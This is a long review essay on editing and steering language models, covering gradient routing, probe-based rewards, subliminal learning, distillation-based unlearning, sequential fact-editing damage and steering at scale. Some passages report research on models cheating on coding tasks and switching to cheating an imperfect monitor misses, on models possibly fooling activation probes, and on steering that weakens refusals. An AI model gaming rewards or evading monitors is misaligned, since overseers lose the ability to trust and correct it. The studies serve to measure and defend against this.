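A small example shows how projecting out a known direction during training can delay a behaviour without preventing it. Let the strength of pirate talk be y = x₁ + 0.1x₂, where x₁ is the component along the known direction and x₂ is the component along another direction with a tenth of the effect. Training minimises (1 − y)², and the projection holds x₁ at zero. Compared with training x₁ alone, the gradient is a tenth as large and each unit of change in x₂ has a tenth of the effect on y, so y rises about 100 times more slowly. It still approaches 1 as x₂ approaches 10. A short experiment could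 therefore end before the pirate talk appears and make the projection look successful.

The essay gives no measurements for the pirate example, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that cleverer methods succeed where the simple one fails. Glass and colleagues, who are outside the company, provide some indirect support, since refusals returned by another route in their edited models. But they edited the weights before training and did not change the gradient, so their experiment doesn't test the projection itself.

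Whether a method works against gradient descent also seems to depend on the data. CAFT projects a concept out of the activations, yet Goodfire lists it as an inspiration, along with preventative steering and gradient routing. A model can't predict pirate text well without producing pirate words, so blocking one direction leaves an error that training keeps pushing the model to reduce. If the model can write insecure code without the malicious concept, blocking that concept leaves no such error. On this reading, CAFT should work when the model can fit the data without the unwanted concept, and should fail, perhaps slowly, when it can't.

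### Sending unwanted learning to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted material but controls where. In its simplest form, it multiplies each weight's update by a mask that depends on the training example x:

θ ← θ − η · m(x) · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a weight, η the learning rate, L the loss and m(x) the mask for example x. When m(x) is 1, the example updates the weight as usual, and when it is 0, the example leaves the weight unchanged. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions. A developer can mask the updates so that examples about, say, biology change only a designated set of weights, and then set those weights to zero after training.

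Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried this on a language model with 0.7 billion weights. They picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and sent the updates from those tokens to 80 units in each MLP component of the first eight layers. Deleting the units damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.687 on biology text and 1.939 on ordinary web text. They repaired the damage with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore the biology with 20 steps on two biology documents. At its lowest, the loss on biology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. This means the typical probability of the correct next token was about 17% lower than before on biology and 3% lower on web text. Some of the removal therefore lasted, though retraining on two documents is a mild test.

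Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage over simply deleting labelled examples from the training data, because labels are usually incomplete and routing can also catch unwanted examples that nobody labelled. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" as well as "California", and adding a single number to the entry steered the model towards writing about California. They call this effect absorption. Once the designated weights handle a topic, they also reduce the error on unlabelled examples of it, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Preventative steering relies on much the same effect, but uses a fixed vector in place of the designated weights.

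In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of whether the method survives further training. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights during training so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After deleting the reserved weights, they fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally.

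| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving out articles labelled as biology | 325 |
| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment as well | 350 |
| Gradient routing | 350 |

Gradient routing therefore withstood relearning seven times as long as ordinary unlearning (RMU), and as long as filtering the material out of the training data. Part of this durability may come from the model being slightly weaker, since routing slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5–6% of the computation. Shilov and colleagues checked this by comparing the routed model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later stages of relearning, the routed model resisted only about as well as the more loosely filtered of these. The difference in general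 performance is less likely to explain the large advantage over RMU.

In a separate experiment, they measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the weights that remain after deletion. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and then removed Spanish from it. Afterward, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

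Both experiments trained models from scratch, which few developers can afford to repeat for each new thing they want to remove. Ward and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning on an existing model. They added two sets of new units to each MLP component, one to keep and one to discard. An imperfect monitor flagged some of the attempts in which the model cheated. Flagged attempts updated only the set to be discarded, at double strength, and all other attempts updated both sets. The model also trained on separate programming problems with the set to be discarded switched off, so that it would work properly without those units.

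The monitor could recognise only one kind of cheating. When Ward and colleagues used it in the usual way, to lower the reward for flagged attempts, the model gave up that kind and learned another, which it used on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before they deleted the second set of units, and on almost none afterwards. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Adding and deleting the same units without routing left it cheating on about 22% of attempts, so the masks accounted for most of the effect. Two of the researchers, Alex Cloud and Alexander Turner, helped to invent gradient routing. These results were measured straight after the deletion, so they don't establish whether the cheating would return under further reinforcement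 learning. It presumably would if a developer used the same faulty reward again without the masks.

### A reward from a frozen copy

Developers can also use a model's internals to decide what to reward. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in activations, such as whether a claim is false. Training a model to satisfy a probe on its own activations is risky because the model might learn to change the activations the probe reads without changing its behavior. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to avoid this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. Their work comes from Goodfire, whose essay cites it as evidence for the rule about gradient descent.

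In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. Probes first flag doubtful claims in the model's answer, and the model writes a response that keeps, withdraws or corrects each one. A frozen copy of the model is then run on the response, further probes score the copy's activations, and reinforcement learning adjusts the trained model's weights to raise the score. The trained model can't raise its reward by disguising its own activations, since they don't affect the score. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

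The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that reduction depended on the monitoring. Of the 58 points, 35 came from the model being more careful in the rest of an answer after a correction was placed in it, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and this is the reduction that remains when the developer switches off the monitoring and corrections. The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the improvement wasn't just a result of saying less. With the same monitoring and corrections but no training, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

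Training didn't seem to make the probes less reliable. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, the probes did about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. That comparison covers a single training run, and the same outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers, so the labels and grades could share errors. Goodfire says the approach has held up through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious and think further optimisation could plausibly change the result. The 10% that remains is an ordinary learned change, with no obvious protection against being overwritten by later fine-tuning.

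### Steering that passes through a model's outputs

A steering vector doesn't change the weights of the model it is applied to, but it can change those of another model trained on the first one's output. Developers often use this kind of training, called distillation, in which a student model learns from text written by a teacher model. In one case, known as subliminal learning, researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, have it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tune another copy of the same model on the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way named the cat as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%.

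Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher's instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar vector. They tested this by steering teachers instead of instructing them, using vectors for traits such as happiness or talking like a pirate, as well as random vectors. After training a student on each teacher's numbers, they measured the cosine similarity between the average shift in the student's activations and the teacher's vector. Under LoRA, the similarity rose above 0.5 for every vector within 1,000 steps. Under full fine-tuning, it was above 0.3 for every trait. For comparison, students trained on ordinary numbers in the cat-style experiments scored about 0.1.

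A similarity of 0.5 means that a quarter of the shift, measured by squared length, lies along the teacher's vector, and 0.3 means 9%. So the students learned much besides the vector, especially under full fine-tuning. Learning the vector also didn't always change behaviour. The students learned random vectors as reliably as meaningful ones, but the random vectors produced no trait. When the teacher had an instruction instead of a vector, full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference in any of the three models that Blank and colleagues tried.

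Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), a separate group at the University of Chicago, found the effect even more fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, which limits how complex a change the matrices can make. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 20.8% of its answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with a normal rate of 8.9%. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the wording around the question, as the rank-32 student's rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. A developer who wants a steered behaviour to carry over would do better to train on text that displays it.

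### Distilling into fresh weights

In subliminal learning, the student starts as a copy of the teacher's underlying model. Starting from random weights instead changes what the student picks up, and this can make unlearning last longer. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialised network to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until each behaved almost identically to it. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialised network took about as long as the English-only model.

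Matching the outputs had hidden the bilingual model's Korean without removing what it needed to produce it. The fresh network had no hidden Korean ability because it had learned only from outputs that showed no Korean. When the teacher was a model imperfectly unlearned with any of three standard methods, including RMU, distilling it into a fresh network also made the removed ability slower to return.

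Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They replaced the unlearned model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to lose and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. They then trained the damaged network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. A higher α made the removal last longer but the repair more expensive. At the strongest settings, the removal lasted as well as if they had retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

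The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made model with about 2 billion weights. Hazardous knowledge removed this way still returned more slowly, but the removal lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88%. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

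Distillation could also help an edit such as SOLAR's brevity last, because a fresh network trained on the edited model's short answers would not inherit the original model's mechanisms for writing long ones. The new network could still learn to write at length from later examples, so a developer could expect at most a slower return to long answers.

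## Side effects and the cost of many edits

An edit that survives retraining may still not be worth making if it damages the rest of the model. *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) reproduces the CounterFact entry for Danielle Darrieux, in which the edit changes her mother tongue from French to English. The quoted prompts in the table below come from that entry, and the others are further checks a developer might make.

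| Prompt | What the edited model should do | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | Answer English | The edit didn't work |
| "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" | Answer English | The edit depends on the wording |
| Is Darrieux's first language Germanic or Romance? | Answer Germanic | The model hasn't updated what follows from the new fact |
| "The native language of Montesquieu is" | Still answer French | The edit changed neighbouring facts |
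| School mathematics problems | Solve as many as before | The model lost general ability |
| A page of ordinary prose | Predict it as well as before | The model lost coherence |
| Requests for help with a crime | Refuse as often as before | The edit changed unrelated behaviour |

The consequences of a changed fact, such as the Germanic answer, are its ripple effects. The rows from Montesquieu down all test locality.

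One CounterFact edit changes Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. The edit counts as successful if the model then gives "English" a higher probability than "French" for her, and a neighbouring fact counts as intact if "French" still has the higher probability for Montesquieu. Each test compares only two answers, so a ruined model scores about 50% on both. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 20,877 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 one after another, after which the model scored 51% on edited facts and 49% on neighbouring ones. After a similar run on zsRE, where the model has to produce the right answer, it scored 1%.

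Researchers often combine the scores for success, rewording and neighbouring facts in a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. When Caddeo and colleagues edited GPT-J by fine-tuning one layer, the three scores were 100%, 97.0% and 10.2%. Their harmonic mean is 25.3%, compared with an ordinary average of 69%.

For general ability, researchers use benchmarks such as MMLU or GLUE, a collection of short language tasks like judging whether a film review is positive. A common check on coherence is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

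PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

### What should follow from a new fact

Models often learn an edited fact without its consequences. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, used WikiBigEdit, a stream of real changes to the database Wikidata, to make 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B. The model then correctly answered 78.9% of questions about the edited facts but only 37.2% of the questions that required several steps of reasoning.

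With one part of the method switched off, the edits had almost no effect. The model scored 39.1% on the edited questions, the same as before editing, and 29.9% on the multi-step ones. The full method improved direct answers by about 40 percentage points but multi-step answers by only about 7. The gap may arise because editors like ROME attach the new value to a key computed from the subject's name, and a question that reaches the fact without naming the subject may never produce that key.

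A model can fail to recall an edited fact when only the format of the prompt changes. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts using questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" When they rephrased successfully edited questions as sentences to complete, the model got about 70% of them wrong.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains a model on stories that put each new fact in context, along with questions that require reasoning from that fact. The stories helped in every setting tested, and MMLU scores didn't fall. The method is closer to ordinary training than to an edit computed by formula, as in ROME.

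### Why damage accumulates

An edit changes weights that also store other facts, including earlier edits. In the two-entry example used for ROME, an editor that ignores which keys are common changes the rows of W from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 2). The Space Needle's key, (1, 1), then returns (1, 3) as intended, but the unrelated key (1, 0) now returns (1, 1) instead of (1, 0).

A second edit can repair that, giving rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). But the Space Needle's key then returns (1, 2), so the repair undoes half of the first edit.

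Repeated edits also make the matrix larger. For this simplified formula, Liu and colleagues prove that

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. In the example it starts at 2, and the first edit adds (10 − 2)/2 = 4.

A larger matrix produces larger outputs, and the search for the next new value starts from the current output, so new values get longer too. Liu and colleagues measured new values growing faster than the old values they replaced, which made the matrix grow roughly exponentially. For example, if each edit added 0.5% to the matrix's squared size, 1,000 edits would multiply it by about 147.

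This growth affects how the model processes text unrelated to the edits. On 1,000 such factual prompts, the edited layer's activations had shifted somewhat after 100 MEMIT edits and much further after 500. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in their training, which could explain why so many abilities fail at the same time.

### Forgetting in the 2024 tests

Gupta and colleagues applied up to 1,000 CounterFact edits in a row to GPT-J and GPT2-XL. With ROME, almost every new edit worked at first, but accuracy on neighbouring facts steadily fell and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost most of the edited facts and could no longer do simple language tasks. New edits also began to fail. MEMIT caused the same gradual and then sudden decline. Fine-tuning a single layer caused no sudden collapse, but the model lost earlier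 edits much faster than with ROME.

Each collapse came from a single edit, which moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. Such edits can do this without any earlier edits. Caddeo and colleagues tried 1,000 ROME edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and four raised perplexity above 1,000. Editing the same four facts did this in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

If 0.4% of facts are this dangerous, a random series of edits would reach the first after 250 edits on average, and a series of 1,000 would include at least one 98% of the time. Gupta and colleagues saw models collapse at roughly this point, so the sudden phase may partly result from happening to edit one of these facts. All four facts concern places, and Caddeo and colleagues suspect that changing them disturbs many related facts. The four prompts also begin with a one-word subject, such as "Chicago" or "Bay",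 which might matter more than the topic.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested more editors on harder benchmarks, including MMLU and school mathematics. Most editors preserved general ability for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits made one at a time, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Even dozens of edits could make a model somewhat less safe, as measured by tests of truthfulness and toxic language.

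Instruction-tuned models declined more slowly. In a comparison of six Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, larger models also declined more slowly under ROME, but not under MEMIT. The MEMIT comparison could hardly detect any decline smaller than a collapse, because these models scored only about 25–28% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

### Editors since 2025

Newer editors last far longer. Liu and colleagues stop the matrix from growing by rescaling every new value to a fixed length τ, which they measure on the unedited model:

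v ← τv / ‖v‖

Researchers made CounterFact edits to Llama 3 one at a time. Rescaling delayed collapse from 400 edits to 1,500 for MEMIT, and from 4,000 to more than 21,000 for AlphaEdit. Scores on most language tasks held steady through all 20,877 edits, though the model got noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases. Neighbouring facts were affected much more, with the share that stayed intact falling from 89.8% to 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

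RLEdit and UltraEdit, both from 2025, use a different safeguard, which Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, both methods compute a gradient showing how a layer's output should change, subtract the average gradient of all edits so far, and divide by the standard deviation of those gradients. Subtracting the average removes any shift the edits have in common. Without this step, a shared shift would grow 10,000-fold over 10,000 edits, while unrelated shifts would partly cancel and grow only about 100-fold.

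The average gets more accurate as edits accumulate, and later edits worked better when they followed earlier ones. Ma and colleagues' editor, StableEdit, therefore makes a few warm-up edits first. All three editors largely preserved Llama 3's scores on five GLUE tasks through 30,000 edits. StableEdit's success rate on WikiBigEdit fell from 81% after 17,000 edits to 72% after 500,000, so some forgetting continued.

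Ma and colleagues' test of unrelated knowledge is a poor measure of damage from editing. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3's score on unrelated items rose from 0.3% before editing to 69.2% after 20,000 edits, presumably because the edits trained the model to answer in the form the test requires.

Success also depends on how many facts each update changes. Liu and colleagues changed one fact per update, while Ma and colleagues changed 100. The table gives the share of edited zsRE questions that Llama 3 answered correctly after 19,000–20,000 edits.

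| Editor | One fact per update (Liu and colleagues) | 100 facts per update (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 22.3% | 86.1% |
| UltraEdit | 77.6% | 90.1% |
| RLEdit | 81.6% | 91.1% |

The unedited model scored about 36%, so applying AlphaEdit's edits one at a time made it worse. Ma and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, which may explain some of the gap. Damage also has fewer chances to build up over 200 updates than over 19,000.

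Papers on other recent editors report similar progress, usually in tests run by the editors' designers. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and still gave good answers after 20,000 edits, when competing editors often failed, especially on facts edited earlier. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) adds tests of mathematics and coding. Its editor preserved these abilities better than competing editors over 10,000 edits, while AlphaEdit did well at first but then declined. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes facts into a separate memory indexed by short word sequences, and kept over 96% of the model's average score on six language tasks after 5,000 edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) evaluates edits on text the model writes freely, and also reports less damage than existing editors cause at 5,000 edits.

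A few dozen edits can still lower performance on a harder test. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies edits to several facts about the same subject. Its editor's overall score on Llama 3.1 was 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40. Editors like ROME have difficulty with facts about one person because those facts share nearly the same key, so their new values conflict.

### How hard a steering vector can push

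Steering does not damage the weights, but it can make the model worse at other things while the vector is active. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In each model, Raj steered seven behaviours up and down, giving 56 combinations in all. For each combination, Raj sought the most effective strength that kept losses on three benchmarks within a set limit, then checked both the behaviour and the losses at that strength on new questions.

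| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Combinations that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from lost ability. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because Raj required the pessimistic end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit.

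At steering strengths chosen to limit losses on the three benchmarks to 3 points, accuracy on a separate school mathematics test fell by 10.2 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, though, and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and stronger steering generally raised it more.

The vectors also worked less well when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. But steering hallucination (made-up claims) in either direction raised its average score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4.

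*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tests steering in Llama 2 on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on how the vectors were built, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on 29% to 43% of inputs. For individual sets of questions, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures count any shift in the wrong direction, however small, so the model's final answer may often have stayed the same.

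They found that a developer can partly predict this from the prompts used to build the vector. Each pair of prompts gives its own difference in activations, and steering was more reliable when these differences pointed the same way. It also helped if the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector, which Braun and colleagues measure as

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ is a group's mean and σ its standard deviation. Means 4 apart give d′ = 4 if both standard deviations are 1, but only 1 if both are 4, in which case the groups overlap heavily.

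Steering can also change behaviour on subjects unrelated to the one it appears to target. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in average activations between models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and the original models. Adding this difference to the activations of the original models made all six comply with harmful requests on unrelated subjects more often than before, and more often than the fine-tuned models did. The difference produced by fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect.

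This is a reason to be careful about where a vector comes from, but it doesn't mean that a vector for brevity would make a model malicious. The tests also measured willingness to help with harmful requests, so they are better evidence of weaker refusals than of spontaneous malice. At the highest strength, harmful answers disappeared only because almost none of the model's output made sense.

### Undoing an edit

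Restoring saved weights, switching off a steering vector or deleting an entry from GRACE's codebook undoes an edit exactly, but removing one edit from a long series is harder. In the two-entry example, subtracting the first edit after making the second leaves rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the key (1, 0), which the second edit had repaired, now returns (1, −1).

Caddeo and colleagues tried to undo edits without saved weights by running the same editor again with the old and new answers swapped. After ROME edited GPT-J and then reversed the edit, the model preferred the original answer on 99.9% of prompts and 97.9% of rewordings. For the unedited GPT-J, Liu and colleagues report about 85% and 82%. The reverse edit therefore seems to have stored the old fact more firmly than pretraining had.

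Neighbouring facts appeared to recover completely, with 79.0% intact after the edit and 83.9% after the reversal, compared with 83.7% in Liu and colleagues' unedited model. But this test can miss damage, because CounterFact's neighbours share the original answer. If reversing the Darrieux edit made the model say "French" more often for everyone, the score for neighbours such as Montesquieu would rise. This seems to have happened with single-layer fine-tuning, where the neighbour score rose from 10.2% after the edit to 99.3% after the reversal, far higher than in an unedited model.

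Perplexity measurements suggest that reversing an edit acts more like making a second edit than erasing the first. With ROME on GPT-J, the median perplexity increase over the original model was 0.01% after the edit and 0.04% after the reversal. With single-layer fine-tuning, the median increase rose from 2.1% to 7.9%. These changes are small, but the reversals moved median perplexity further from the original. In the worst ROME case, perplexity after the reversal was over a million times its original value.

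### Damage and survival

None of these studies tested whether edits with worse side effects disappear sooner under fine-tuning, so any link between damage and survival is an inference. One plausible link is that a developer who notices that an edited model has got worse at mathematics will probably train it further to repair the loss, and further training removed many of the edits that Cheng and colleagues tested.

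Making edits gentler might avoid the repair but leave them too weak to last, much as small unlearning changes often didn't survive 4-bit rounding.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that an edit can do less damage without being weaker, at least at first. On 1,000 separate edits, rescaling the values didn't lower the success rate of either MEMIT or AlphaEdit. In the quarter of cases where rescaling shortened the values most, MEMIT's success rate fell by 0.8 percentage points and its success on rewordings by 2.8, while AlphaEdit's stayed the same. Fine-tuning models edited with and without rescaling would show whether the smaller edits last as long.

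## Whether the methods still work in larger models

A developer who moves to a larger model trained from scratch has to collect activations, find a direction and choose a layer again, and the procedure may not work on the new model. The language models in the fact-editing tests above had at most 12 billion weights, so most of the evidence about the effect of size comes from steering experiments, and their results conflict.

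Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that steering gets weaker as models grow. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead reports that more concepts can be steered in larger models. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared a small model with a large one in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* and found about the same peak effect in both. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models in *Steering off Course* and found big differences between them that were only weakly linked to size.

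| Study | Models | What the researchers steered | What they measured | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights | Refusal, in multiple-choice questions | Largest change at any layer | Falls, mostly before 13 billion |
| Billa | Pythia with 0.16 to 6.9 billion weights | Choices between two words, such as "Europe" and "Asia" | Rise in one word's probability | Rises at first, then flat |
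| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights | Personality and safety traits, in multiple-choice questions | Largest change at any strength | About the same |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights | Word tasks, such as antonyms and translation | Accuracy compared with putting examples in the prompt | Unclear |

### Refusal in three Llama 2 models

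Ali and colleagues gave the chat versions of Llama 2 harmful requests with two possible answers, one refusing and one complying. They computed a difference-of-means vector from the two kinds of answer, added it at one layer at a time, and recorded how much the share of refusals changed. They then fitted a curve to the largest change in each model:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·exp(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of weights in billions. The curve gives a y of about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. y appears to be a share of answers, which would make these changes of about 21, 9 and 8 percentage points.

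A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three values that drop and then level off, so fitting this one left no data to test it. Outside the fitted range, at 1 billion weights, it gives a change of 1.66, although a share can't change by more than 1. It also doesn't predict that steering will stop working, because the exponential term has almost vanished by 13 billion weights and a model with a trillion weights would get the same 0.08 as the one with 70 billion.

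Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models do more computation after the vector is added, which overwhelms its effect. Their own results fit this explanation poorly. The effect more than halved between the smallest and middle versions of Llama 2, which have 32 and 40 layers, but barely changed between the middle version and the largest, which has 80.

Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it in all three models. Ali and colleagues think RLHF had already pushed the models close to always refusing, which left little room to increase refusal. Other behaviours might therefore show a different trend, but the researchers tested only refusal.

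### The strength a larger model needs

A simpler explanation for the decline is that larger models may need vectors applied at greater strength. Hao and colleagues tried a range of strengths on two sizes of Llama 3, using questions about personality, politics and traits such as power-seeking. The vectors increased the intended answers at strengths between 0 and 2 in the smaller model and between 0 and 6 in the larger one. Plotted against strength, the two models' responses had similar shapes and peaked at about the same height, but the larger model's was spread over a wider range.

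If the stretch is threefold, a strength of 1 in the larger model has only the effect of a strength of one third in the smaller one. An experiment that used the same strength at every size would then find that steering weakens as models grow, even though a stronger vector would work just as well. Ali and colleagues seem to have run such an experiment, since they list stronger vectors among the tests still to be done. However, the two studies used different generations of Llama and mostly different behaviours, so someone would have to vary the strength on Llama 2 to confirm that this explains the weakening.

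It's less clear whether steering does more damage in larger models. Hao and colleagues also asked both models 540 questions written to resemble real use. Steering made no obvious difference to the intended behaviour in either model, but the smaller model's answers lost coherence much faster as the steering strength increased. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage.

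Their MMLU scores are hard to reconcile with their conclusion. At a strength of 2, vectors built from 89 examples raised the smaller model's score by 3.7% and lowered the larger model's by 8.4%. Vectors built from a single example lowered the smaller model's score by 30.7% and the larger model's by 60.0%. The conflict is greater if a strength of 2 is a relatively smaller change for the larger model.

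### Concepts that become easier to read

Billa wanted to predict which concepts steering would affect before trying it, and used the logit lens to do so. A model's last step turns the final residual stream into a next-token prediction, and the logit lens applies that same step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the lens is right at a layer if its top prediction is "France". Billa scores each concept by the share of prompts the lens gets right at the best layer.

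Billa ran this on five Pythia models, using 23 concepts with two possible answers each, such as metal or wood. A concept counts as steerable if its score is above 0.1. Billa separately added a difference-of-means vector and measured how much the probability of the target word rose.

| Pythia model (weights) | Concepts counted as steerable | Average rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
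| 160 million | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

As models grow, the number of steerable concepts nearly doubles, then levels off after 2.8 billion weights. This count depends only on what can be read with the lens. The measured effect of steering grew roughly 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest, as Billa reports, but all of that growth came between the two smallest models. A model with 410 million weights responded as strongly as one 17 times its size.

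The lens score predicted the steering effect better in larger models. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.42 in the smallest Pythia to 0.86 in the largest. Concepts that scored near zero on both measures partly inflate these correlations. Among concepts with a lens score above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 in the Pythia with 2.8 billion weights and 0.84 in a Llama with 8 billion. Concepts that the lens could read in a small Qwen model also tended to be the ones that steering affected in the Llama, so the same concepts seem to be easy or hard in different models.

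A clear direction still doesn't guarantee a working edit, as one of the Llamas in Aamir and Bin Adil's trivia study showed.

Billa's results also show how a developer could conclude that steering has failed after testing only the wrong layer. Many researchers steer at a middle layer by default. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, adding a vector from "London" towards "Paris" at layer 13 had no effect. Adding one at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Ali and colleagues found that steering refusal worked best about 40% of the way through the network. The best layer therefore depends on the concept, and a fair test of a new model requires searching for it again.

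### Tests across model families

Da Silva and colleagues tested two ways of turning examples of a task into a vector. For a function vector, they ran a model on prompts that each contained ten examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They took the attention heads that mattered most for the task, averaged each one's output over the prompts, and summed the averages. Adding this vector to the residual stream should make the model perform the task on a prompt without examples. For a task vector, they copied the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples and substituted it for the stream at the same layer in a prompt without them.

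The tests covered 11 tasks and used the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt as the baseline. With the original settings, function vectors reached 90% of that baseline in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching for better settings raised this share to 52%, while task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. The 52% is a favorable estimate, because the search tried 64 combinations of strength and number of heads at every layer and kept the best result for each model and task.

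The gap between 20% and 52% suggests that many apparent failures on new models come from reusing old settings. In the original work on function vectors, about 10 heads were usually enough in GPT-J. On a test of country capitals, a version of Mistral with 7 billion weights needed 128 heads before the vector worked at all, and the vector kept improving up to 512 heads, half of the model's total.

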